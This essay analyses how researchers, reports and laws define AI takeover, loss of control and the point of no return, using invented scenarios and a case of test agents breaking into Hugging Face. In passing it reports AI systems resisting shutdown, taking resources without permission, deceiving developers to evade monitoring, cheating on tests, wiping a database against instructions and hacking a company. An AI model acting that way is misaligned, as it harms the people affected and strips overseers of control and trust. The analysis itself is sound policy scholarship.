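# When an AI takeover or loss of control counts as losing: definitions of the point of no return

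## What takeover, loss of control and the point of no return mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain, against the will of the people they displace, enough power to decide what happens to humanity. The worry dates back to the early days of computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced some form of it, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report is a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. Experts still disagree widely about how likely a takeover is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

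People also disagree about what would count as defeat. Suppose AI systems escape from the company that built them, but governments could still stop them. The company has clearly lost something, since it can no longer switch off its own product. Whether anyone else has lost depends on whose defeat we mean and on how we define a few terms that people sometimes use interchangeably.

### The terms

Takeover, as defined above, means that AI systems gain power and people lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between the two. He defines power, roughly, as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or general-purpose technology. Even if AI systems gained a great deal of power in this sense, it would take a further argument to show that people had lost theirs.

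Loss of control means that some party can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Writers differ on who that party is and whether control can be regained. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, uses the phrase for something close to takeover. He says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or acquiring resources without permission. A loss of control is the extreme case, where rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Carlsmith prefers this term to "AI takeover", which suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AI systems could go rogue separately, continue to fight and trade among themselves, and still end up with all the power, much as humans came to dominate the planet without any one group planning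 it. He does not count power that people hand over voluntarily as a loss of control.

A point of no return is the time after which a given group, with the means it has, can no longer bring about an acceptable outcome or much change its chances. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, dates takeover this way, from the position of people who work to reduce the risk. The date depends on the group, so a campaign group with no money left and no allies in government could pass its point of no return years before a large state did.

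Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to command resources or affect the decisions that shape their lives, whether or not anything harms them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a milder and a harsher economic form. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer through redistribution or the capital they own, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

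An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, so people could live through one. Kulveit and colleagues hold that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Bales leaves open whether some cases of disempowerment might be desirable, since it matters whether a cruel dictator loses control of a society or a democracy loses control of itself.

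### Takeover before, after or without a point of no return

A takeover can come after the point of no return. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI system is still under guard, but nobody knows how to align it (give it goals that fit those of the people it is meant to serve). Rival developers will soon release their own versions, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. In Kokotajlo's view, the people trying to prevent a takeover have already lost by then, even though the takeover itself might take years.

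A takeover could also come before the point of no return. AI systems might take power while they still depended on human workers to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and people could then bargain by refusing to work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discusses that dependence in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. She calls AI that can sustain itself without people "a pretty late milestone", and one that AI systems would seem to need to reach before they could kill everyone. So people might still be able to win after a takeover, until AI systems became self-sufficient. Their chances would depend on how many people a given population of AI systems needed and whether those people needed expertise or could simply follow instructions, which are both questions Cotra raises. A few thousand unskilled workers under guard would have little to bargain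 with. Cotra is describing a technical milestone, not a revolt, so it is only an inference that people could undo a takeover this way. If they did, the takeover would have happened without a point of no return.

Humanity could also permanently lose its future without an AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people's work and thought, and that these systems could drift away from human interests once AI supplies both more competitively.

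In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that there was a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* divides that figure into 22 percentage points for takeover, 9 for mass death by other means, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for other failures during rapid technological change, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. These are one person's rough guesses, but they place slightly more than half of the danger outside takeover.

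### Who loses control, what they lose, and how hard it is to get back

A definition of loss of control has to specify who loses control, what exactly they lose, and how hard it is to get back. Writers who seem to disagree about the danger sometimes differ on only one of these points.

Definitions of loss of control differ on who must have lost it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider control lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control. If AI systems escaped the control of the company that built them, Uuk and colleagues would call that a loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues would not, provided some government could actually step in without unacceptable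 losses.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. One group can control a situation in which another has lost control, and people who lose control at a lower level may keep it at a higher one. For example, a firm may be unable to stop a runaway program but still able to cut the power to the building. The claim that "humans" have lost control is incomplete without specifying which humans and at what level. If a tyrant ruled with obedient machines, nearly everyone would have lost control, but the tyrant would have more of it than anyone in history.

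Chin and colleagues complain that most writers on loss of control never say what people would lose. Many have in mind control *of the AI systems*, meaning the power to constrain what the systems do. Chin and colleagues care more about control of outcomes, and define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. He has control over his crops but cannot get what he wants from them. People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it, if enough disruption stops them from achieving their goals. They might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems.

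Chin and colleagues accept that, under their definition, AI far below superintelligence (AI that would vastly outdo people at nearly every mental task) can cause a loss of control, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. This broad definition is useful for tracing how things go wrong, but it cannot by itself mark when defeat is final, because people have lost control in this sense many times and recovered.

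Bales divides the loss differently, into three kinds of disempowerment:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. Power over someone is not always of this kind: a good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming friendships.
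- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Someone could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated if they had a full private life but no influence on where civilisation goes. Whether that person has lost what matters is a question about value, which we can't answer by describing the AI systems. Bales also cautions that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he regards the case for expecting that as speculative.

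Control also differs from alignment. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. A system that robustly does so for its developers stays under their control. But developers might also keep control of a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with theirs, through sufficient safety measures. Misalignment therefore threatens control but is not itself a loss of control. Because a system is always aligned to a particular party, one that serves its developer perfectly may not benefit the rest of the world.

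Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that existing definitions of loss of control conflict on how hard control is to regain. Some imply that there is no clear path to regaining it, while others cover failures that an operator could fix within hours. They propose grading losses of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt). A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible.

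The grading helps with disasters that have a clear end. It helps less with cases where humanity survives but never regains power, because Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment from their study as too uncertain for their method. Their term "persistence" also concerns only halting harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. A government might shut down every rogue system and still be unable to restore the institutions or trust people had before, so "getting control back" can mean either stopping the harm or restoring what was lost.

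Bengio and colleagues treat control as lost when regaining it would be "extremely costly or impossible", which groups together two different situations. People have no decision left to make if regaining control is impossible, but if it is still possible, they have to choose whether to do it and might decide that the sacrifice is too great.

### Five invented cases

The five cases below are hypothetical and are not forecasts. Each one takes as given some facts that would be uncertain in real life, such as whether people could ever regain power, so that the definitions can be compared on the same facts.

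1. *Costly recovery.* Copies of an AI system run on computers in several countries, against the will of the company that developed it. The company has tried to delete them, but new copies appear faster than its engineers can find the old ones. Governments acting together could end this only by shutting down much of the internet, and with it a large part of banking, trade and medical care. They have not yet decided whether to do so.

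2. *Divided AIs.* AI systems that no human directs together hold most of the world's military and economic power. They do not cooperate with one another, and they compete for energy and computers. Governments can no longer choose the course of events, but they keep some vetoes, meaning that they can still block certain outcomes. They can, for example, refuse the use of some ports and power stations.

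3. *Drift.* Every AI system does what its owner tells it to do. Elections continue, the count is honest and the winners take office. Over the years, however, companies, ministries and courts have passed so many decisions to AI systems that votes no longer change what happens. No one planned this, and no AI system seized anything.

4. *Human seizure.* One national leader uses AI systems to run the army, the police and the administration, and through them comes to rule the world. The systems obey the leader in everything and would stop at a word. Because the leader no longer needs soldiers or officials to go along, nobody else has any means of refusing an order or forcing a change of ruler.

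5. *Benign takeover.* AI systems have taken power from every government, against the will of the people who held it, and now rule. People cannot regain that power by any means. They live well: they are healthy and safe, they have plenty, and they spend their days largely as they please.

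## The point of no return as the end of one group's influence

In a post on the online forum LessWrong on 21 October 2020, Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters in an AI takeover is the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He was thinking about career planning. If AI will take over soon, a career plan that takes many years to produce benefits is a poor choice, because they may come too late. Kokotajlo accepted that reasoning but thought people were using the wrong date. They pictured a takeover as AI systems in firm political control of the world, ordering humans about and monopolising violence. People who work on AI risk could lose their chance to prevent this years earlier, even before the milestones that forecasters liked to use, such as the world economy doubling in size within four years or the release of a superhuman AI.

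### Three ways to be too late

Kokotajlo gives three examples in which AI systems do not yet rule anything. One is the superhuman AI under guard, described earlier, which rival developers will soon copy. Once the rivals release their versions, people could counter them only with another misaligned AI.

In another example, no single AI system is very impressive, but many systems, each good at a narrow range of tasks, have spread through the economy, and progress is starting to speed up. AI is improving much faster than the methods for making it safe. It also earns so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow it down or keep it out of positions of power. The people worried about AI wish they had done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement when they faced less opposition. Governments could still pass a law to slow AI down, but the people who want such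 a law can't get it passed.

The remaining example involves AI that is good at little besides persuasion. In this scenario, persuasion tools have ruined public debate in the places that matter for AI policy, and every question has become tribal. Factions with more money and data have better tools, so they dominate the attention of governments and AI developers, none of whom will take the risk from AI seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the people trying to reduce that risk might also have fallen apart as a community, or become worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans. In that case, a group could reach its point of no return even if officials were as willing to listen as ever.

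Kokotajlo compares his idea to a remark by Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk. Ord recommended paying attention to the period in which people can still act, and not to the date of the disaster itself. In the case of climate change, one of his examples, the effects arrive so long after their causes that it can be too late to prevent them well before anyone feels them. Kokotajlo says this is basically his own point. However, the delay in Ord's example comes from the climate itself and constrains everyone who might act, whereas the deadlines in Kokotajlo's examples differ from group to group because they depend largely on who listens to whom.

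Kokotajlo later added a note to the post that separates points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes. A nuclear war or a pandemic, for example, could also end a group's ability to reduce AI risk. He suggests that forecasts about AI should count only the AI-induced kind, while someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider every kind. The distinction isn't always obvious. When a community of risk reducers falls apart, its point of no return is AI-induced if AI persuasion tools split the community, but not if its members simply quarrelled.

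### The falling ball and the net

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post agreed that something has to be prevented before it happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. The commenter considered it a feature of somebody's plans and said it "only makes sense relative to a class of interventions".

The critic's example is a ball with a mass of 1 kilogram, falling with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. When does it become too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until we know what is available to stop it. Suppose someone has a net that can catch the ball only while its momentum (mass times speed) is below X kilogram-metres per second. If the ball starts from rest, its momentum after *t* seconds is 9.8*t*, so the net becomes useless after X/9.8 seconds. (The critic describes X as a limit on force, but the calculation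 works only for momentum.)

A net with a limit of 19.6 would give a point of no return two seconds into the fall, and a net twice as strong would give one at four seconds. The ball falls the same way in both cases, and if it lands after three seconds, the stronger net could have caught it at any time before then. The critic complains that, in practice, nobody can use the point of no return to work out how strong a net to buy, because it depends on the net. Similarly, a group shouldn't forecast its point of no return and then choose a strategy to fit, since a better strategy might have moved the date.

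The critic also doubted that influence ends on any identifiable day. A takeover would be a physical event that a later historian could date. Influence depends on many causes, so it would be surprising if anyone could identify one event as the moment it was lost. The critic argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think that most of the loss has already happened. On this view, some of it came when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

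The post does mention that influence could fade over several years and may already be fading. The critic thought the post should have made this gradual loss its main account and treated the single date as a rough approximation. Another participant defended the post, arguing that people's ability to act will shrink well before AI systems kill anyone, and that plans assuming otherwise will make no sense.

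Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return is relative and said he had never believed otherwise. His post refers explicitly to a "we", which could be a group or a single person whose current influence might drop drastically. He measures the loss from the influence a group has now, so even if the group had far more influence five years ago, its point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". He said he would be happy to call the single date a toy model if he revised the post.

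These replies clarify whose point of no return is meant, but not which plans count as available to that group. A participant in the discussion noted that people always "could" sit down at a computer and type in the code of a friendly superintelligence, so there would be basically no point of no return. That plan shouldn't count, because nobody knows what to type. But if a plan is unavailable to a group that doesn't know how to carry it out, the group might delay its point of no return by learning something.

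Measuring the loss from the present also makes the date keep moving later. Suppose a group's influence halves every five years and counts as "mostly dried up" once it falls to a tenth of its current level. Whenever the group calculates its point of no return, the date will be about 17 years away, so it will never find that the date has passed, even though it can do less and less. The group could avoid this by fixing a starting year, but Kokotajlo gives no rule for choosing one.

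The post's conclusion similarly conflates whether it is too late for the group to change the direction of events with whether the group has significantly less influence than it used to. A group whose influence fell from enormous to moderate would have much less than before, but it could still change the direction of events.

### Influence as a difference between two chances

Kokotajlo does not put influence into numbers. A simple way to do so is to compare what happens if a group does its best with what happens if it does nothing:

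influence = P(acceptable future, if the group follows its best available plan) − P(acceptable future, if the group does nothing)

Here P stands for probability. The best available plan is the one most likely to lead to an acceptable future, out of the plans the group has the money, people, allies and knowledge to carry out. Both probabilities account for how everyone else is likely to behave, including how they would react to the group.

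Suppose an advocacy group wants governments to regulate AI (the numbers here are invented). If the group does nothing, the chance of an acceptable future is 40 percent. Its best campaign would raise this to 45 percent, so its influence is 5 percentage points. Some years later, the chance without the group is still 40 percent, but its best campaign would raise it only to 40.1 percent. The group has lost 98 percent of its influence, and by any reasonable standard its point of no return has passed. But if a coalition of governments could still raise the chance from 40 to 75 percent, the coalition's influence is 35 points, and its point of no return has not passed.

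The group's purpose is to persuade governments, and a group that works by persuasion gets nearly all its influence from the people it persuades. It can therefore have almost no influence while the coalition can still do a lot. Suppose the governments will act only if the group convinces them, and the group can improve the odds only by getting them to act. At the start, its best campaign has a one in seven chance of convincing them, which gives a seventh of 35 points, or 5 points. Later the chance is one in 350, which gives 0.1 points. The governments are as powerful as before but much harder to convince. Adding the group's 5 points to the coalition's 35 would be a mistake because the 5 points are already part of the 35.

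The formula already accounts for the chance that influence comes back. A group might be ignored for years until a public disaster makes ministers eager for its advice, and staying ready for such an opening is one of the plans the formula covers. If there were a one in ten chance that a disaster would restore the group's 5 points of influence, the group's influence today would be at least half a point. An influence of 0.1 points therefore means that the chance of such a comeback is at most one in 50. "No return" here means that a return is very unlikely, not impossible. Some writers instead use "point of no return" for the moment when people can no longer switch AI systems off, or no longer want to.

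### Influence can end because things went well

A group's influence can't be larger than the room left for improvement, so it falls to zero as success becomes certain. If the chance of an acceptable future is 98 percent without the group, even the best possible plan could add only 2 percentage points.

To tell success from failure, we also need the outlook, which is the chance of an acceptable future if the group does nothing. The table shows how influence and outlook combine, again with invented numbers. The first number in each pair is the chance if the group does nothing, and the second is the chance if it follows its best plan.

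| | Good outlook | Bad outlook |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | 70% to 95%. Things are going well, and the group can make them much safer. | 10% to 45%. The group can do a lot of good, but will probably still fail. |
| Low influence | 98% to 98.1%. The problem is nearly solved, and the group has little left to do. | 2% to 2.1%. The group can't help, though someone else might be able to. |

Kokotajlo's definition, read literally, covers both boxes in the bottom row. If other people had nearly eliminated the risk from AI, the risk reducers would have lost the ability to reduce it significantly, because hardly any risk would be left. He obviously doesn't mean this, since he writes about the date when it is "too late". But it is only "too late" if the outlook is bad, and nothing in the definition of influence guarantees that it is.

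Ord's estimate of the risk from AI concerns humanity as a whole and counts only losses of control that turn out badly. In *#72*, by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50 percent. If that happens, he gave humanity an 80 percent chance of surviving the transition and staying in charge of its future. Together these give a 10 percent chance that humanity loses control of the future "in a negative way", as he put it.

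The top right box has a different problem. A group that can raise the chance of success from 10 to 45 percent has a lot of influence, but even its best plan will probably fail. It might keep this influence until shortly before a disaster, and forecasters who looked only at influence would see nothing wrong until then.

### Planning with the date

For someone choosing what to work on, the end of influence is still a better date to plan around than the day of the takeover. Imagine a researcher who can start work now or first spend six years on a doctorate, which would double what she gets done each year afterwards. Suppose each year of ordinary work before the deadline counts as one unit, and work after it counts for nothing. If she plans around a takeover in 14 years, the doctorate looks better, with 16 units against 14. But if her influence ends in eight years, the doctorate yields only 4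 units, while starting now yields 8. The doctorate is the better choice only if she has more than 12 years of influence left.

She could refine this by treating her influence as fading gradually instead of stopping on a single day, which would answer the critic's worry about the continuum. She would then weight each year's work by how much difference it could make at the time. Early work would often count for more, as in Kokotajlo's example of the political movement that was easier to build while opposition was low. But work on a technical problem may count for more later, once people know what the dangerous systems look like.

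Some people think these dates get too much attention. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post that favours the campaign group PauseAI's proposal to pause AI development, argues that most new forecasts make no difference to someone with a strong intervention. It adds that a plan affected by every small update to a forecast is probably too "finicky" to be worth working on. The researcher's case suggests this is partly right. She should do the doctorate whether she has 15 years or 25. But she should choose differently if she has eight years instead of 14, and that doesn't make either option a bad one. People already campaigning for a pause have less reason to care about the date, because they would probably do the same thing in both cases.

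### Why the end of influence is not defeat

The date misleads people who treat it as the day everyone loses. An organisation can pass its point of no return by going bankrupt, without any change in what AI systems can do. In the advocacy group example, the governments might still decide to act for their own reasons, which would raise the chance of an acceptable future to 75 percent years after the group's point of no return.

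The five invented cases give similarly mixed results. In the case of costly recovery, the company's engineers may have run out of useful plans, but governments have not yet decided whether to shut down much of the internet, and a campaign group might still sway them. In the case of divided AI systems, the same group could affect little except how governments use their remaining vetoes. In the case of drift, a group that works by winning elections loses its influence over many years, and no one could say on which day it ended. After the human seizure, everyone except the leader has passed the point of no return. The leader has more influence than anyone, and the future might still go well if the leader had a change of heart.

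In the benign takeover, people can't regain power. If they also have no other way to affect the future, every human group has an influence of zero. The formula gives this result whether their comfortable life is a good outcome or a terrible one. To place them in the table, we would first have to decide whether a future in which people live comfortably without any influence is acceptable.

A natural fix is to let "we" mean all of humanity and to add the condition that the outlook is bad. Humanity would then have lost once no plan open to people could make an acceptable future likely. This would stop one group from mistaking its own failure for everyone's. But the best plan open to humanity is one in which everyone cooperates, and nobody is in a position to choose that plan. For example, a hundred governments might be able to stop a dangerous AI system together, even if none could do it alone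 and each was waiting for the others. Humanity would then count as having a lot of influence under this definition, although each government had almost none.

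## Whose control is lost in official definitions and laws

People who draft a law or an international scientific report have to decide for everyone whose control matters, while a campaign group can decide for itself who "we" are. Official definitions of loss of control differ on this. Some apply only when nobody controls the AI systems. Others apply as soon as the company that built a system, or the person using it, can no longer direct it. Control always belongs to some particular party, as Chin and colleagues argue, so the choice of party often determines whether an event counts as a loss of control.

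### Definitions that require everyone to have lost control

Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* describe loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", but they differ on how hard it must be to get control back. The 2025 edition, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

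The new wording clearly includes some losses that people could reverse. In the case of costly recovery, governments know how to get rid of the escaped copies, but they would have to shut down much of the internet to do it. That is a clear path, although a terrible one, so the 2025 wording may well not have covered this case, while the 2026 wording does. Stix and colleagues had already pointed out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that the 2025 wording left open whether a loss of control counts when recovery is extremely difficult and costly but still possible.

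Someone could also argue that the 2026 wording leaves out a case the old one covered. Whether there is a clear path depends partly on what people know, while cost and possibility depend on the facts. Suppose every escaped copy had a flaw that would let an engineer switch it off in an afternoon, but nobody had found the flaw. People would have no clear path to regaining control, yet regaining it would be neither impossible nor costly for someone who knew about the flaw. It seems more sensible to judge cost by the plans people know how to carry out, and the 2026 wording then covers this case too.

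Bengio and colleagues exclude two things from their discussion of loss of control. The first is the misbehaviour of present-day AI systems, which sometimes produce outputs that conflict with what their developers or users want. Loss of control in their sense would require much greater abilities, including the ability to stop both the company running the system and anyone else from responding. The second is what they call passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they are no longer in control, even though no system has undermined them. The case of drift belongs to this second category, although they cover some similar problems under the heading of human autonomy.

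*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines loss of control differently. It was published in July 2026, after a meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. Its definition covers advanced AI systems that operate "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control", including cases where people passively give control away. The Singapore report kept a phrase that the International Report had dropped five months earlier, although some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International Report and sits on the Singapore steering committee, and Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Singapore report, also advised Bengio on the International Report.

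The two reports differ on two of the five invented cases. Bengio and colleagues count costly recovery as a loss of control, but Casper and Mindermann may not, since there is a clear path back. Casper and Mindermann count drift as a loss of control if voters have no clear way to take decisions back from the AI systems, whereas Bengio and colleagues leave it out.

The two definitions probably agree on the other three cases. Both cover the benign takeover, because nobody can regain power after it. Both also seem to cover the case of divided AI systems, because a veto over some ports and power stations does not give governments control of the systems themselves. Neither covers the human seizure, because the leader controls every system.

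### Definitions about developers, users and operators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that follow the Code must assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, which it defines in terms of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Barrett and colleagues also quote the rest of the definition, which lists possible causes including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

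In this definition, "humans" could mean the developer, the user or everybody. The word "or" could mean that losing one of the three abilities is enough, or that people must have lost all three, just as "lost the ability to walk or talk" usually means that someone can do neither. If a company can still turn off a model that keeps ignoring instructions, it has lost control of the model on the first reading but not on the second.

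Stix and colleagues assume that losing one of the abilities listed in the Code is enough, and conclude that the Code arguably covers AI systems already in use. In one of their examples, a system cheats to get a high score on a test, so the user can't reliably direct it to do the task. In another, a coding system wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. They found it implausible that the International Report's definition would cover either system, because regaining control was simple. They used the 2025 edition, but the 2026 wording gives the same result, since switching off a coding assistant is neither impossible nor extremely costly.

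The difference between the Code and the International Report probably has more to do with what each document is for than with a quarrel between two camps of experts. Bengio chaired both the report and one of the working groups behind the Code. Before releasing a model, a company can check whether its own staff can direct it and shut it down, but it has no way to check whether anyone on Earth could.

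*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. The law applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

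The nearest thing to an explanation comes in the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have behaved in one of three ways:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
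- It carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The words "or user" make the last item broader than it first appears. If a user talks a model out of its developer's safeguards and the model then does everything the user asks, it has escaped the developer's control but not the user's. If a developer has secretly told a model to work against its users, the model has escaped the users' control while obeying the developer. A court might not call either of these "evading" control, since the word suggests that the model acted on its own initiative.

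SB 53 does require developers to report one kind of misbehaviour before anyone gets hurt. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, that is a critical safety incident, provided it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. The clause on loss of control applies only once someone has been hurt, so the early warning in SB 53 comes mainly from the clause on deception.

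On 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate, which defines loss of control much more broadly. The bill lists seven behaviors, any one of which would count as a "loss-of-control scenario". In four of them, an AI system acts against the instructions of its "human designers or operators", breaks their rules, goes beyond the scope they intended, or pursues goals that differ from theirs. In the other three, it changes safety limits without permission, undermines oversight or shutdown, or behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. Only the last mentions harm, so the definition, read literally, would cover minor failures such as a chatbot replying in French when its user had asked for English.

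The definition is so broad that it sounds absurd, but this is tolerable because the bill would use it only to determine what officials measure. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme to estimate how likely each advanced AI system is to cause such scenarios, among other incidents. Developers could not release a system without taking part, and would face fines of at least a million dollars a day if they did. The same definition would be unworkable if a loss-of-control scenario triggered an emergency shutdown.

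### Testing the definitions on two cases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face lost control over who could get into its systems, as any victim of hacking does. None of the official definitions covers this loss, because Hugging Face never controlled the agents. OpenAI's loss of control is closer to what the definitions describe, because its own agents attacked another company. A developer in that position may still be able to switch its agents off, but that is of little use if it doesn't realise it needs to.

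Testers can lose control of what happens in a test without the model resisting them. Suppose they tell a model to break into a practice network, but a configuration mistake gives it access to a real company instead. If the model attacks the company, it may do damage while following its instructions exactly.

The other case involves agents that people release on purpose. Casper and Mindermann cite projects such as Conway and Moltbook as evidence that existing AI agents can act quite independently and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They add that some scientists fear such systems could soon spread online like an invasive species. Suppose someone released an agent like this with no way to recall it, but the company whose computers it rented could still shut it down. The last column of the table shows how each definition would treat that agent.

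| Definition | Whose control counts | Hugging Face break-in | Self-funding agent that its owner can't recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Anyone's | No, if someone could stop the agents at a bearable cost | No |
| Casper and Mindermann | Humans' | No, if there was a clear way to stop the agents | No |
| European Commission | Humans' | Yes, if failing to direct a model is enough | Yes, if "humans" means the owner alone |
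| State of California | The developer's or user's | Without serious harm, reportable only under the clause on deception | Not reportable unless it causes injury or enormous damage |
| U.S. Senate | Designers' or operators' | Yes, assuming OpenAI did not intend the attack | No, if it does what its owner intended |

The two scientific definitions exclude both cases as long as somebody could step in without unacceptable losses. Turning off the computers that run an evaluation, for example, is far less disruptive than shutting down the internet. A newspaper could therefore fairly report that OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July 2026, and Casper and Mindermann could fairly write in the same month that AI systems were not yet capable enough to bring about a loss of control. The newspaper would mean one company's control, while Casper and Mindermann meant humanity's.

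The bill's definition, the broadest of the five, treats the two cases differently. Unless OpenAI meant its agents to attack a real company, they went beyond the scope their operators intended, which is enough for a loss-of-control scenario. But an agent released to earn the money it runs on is doing what its owner wanted, so the definition would not cover it, even though its owner could no longer stop it.

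California's law is the hardest to apply, and it is unclear whether it would require OpenAI to report the break-in. The agents carried out a cyberattack and got out of their developer's control, which resembles two of the kinds of conduct listed under catastrophic risk. However, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage is not reportable on those grounds. That leaves the clause on deception, which would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, and if their behaviour also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause's exception for evaluations might not exempt OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception, not, for example, tests of hacking.

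The same clause would probably not cover the badly configured test imagined above, because a model that attacks the wrong target due to someone else's mistake has not deceived its developer.

### The case for looking at the developer

A definition based on the developer's or operator's loss of control can give a warning while it is still easy to respond. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy institute, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of serious threats. It defines loss of control as the point at which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission, and sets out a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or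 controlled evaluations. Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the harm remain.

The July break-in is hard to place on this scale. It began in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but the victim was a real company, which suggests level 4. The scale assumes that evaluations are contained, and in July that containment failed. A test of whether the operator could keep its agents within their limits would not have this problem.

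A company can also apply such a test immediately. If an agent in training gets past its internet restrictions and contacts a program outside the company, the loss of control would be tiny by any global standard. But the engineers could stop the training run at once, without first working out whether governments could have stopped the agent.

A developer-based definition also makes clear who has to act. Under California's SB 53, a particular company must file a report by a particular date, and it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Nobody could write a similar rule for a loss of control by "anyone", because it wouldn't identify who had to report. Other industries often name a responsible party too, although Stix and colleagues found that regulators use "loss of control" in too many ways for any single meaning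 to carry over to AI. In one of their examples from aviation, a remote pilot can't command a drone. The pilot has lost control of it even if the air force could still shoot it down.

Naming the controller also helps to explain what went wrong. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering that treats a system as a controller that acts on a process and receives information back from it. Control can fail because the controller follows bad rules, misunderstands the process, or receives the information late. An investigator using this method on the July break-in would ask which of these happened. OpenAI might, for example, have wrongly believed that its agents could not reach other companies' computers, or learned too late that they had. An investigator who asked only whether anyone could still stop the agents would have no reason to look for these mistakes.

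The main problem with a developer-based definition is false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry about people "crying wolf" over events that fall short of a loss of control, which could make the danger seem speculative. If every disobedient chatbot counts, officials will hear of losses of control every day and may stop paying attention. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring death or injury, but that requirement removes most of the early warning. A better threshold might be whether a system broke into computers outside the developer's control, which would include the July break-in but not a reply in the wrong language.

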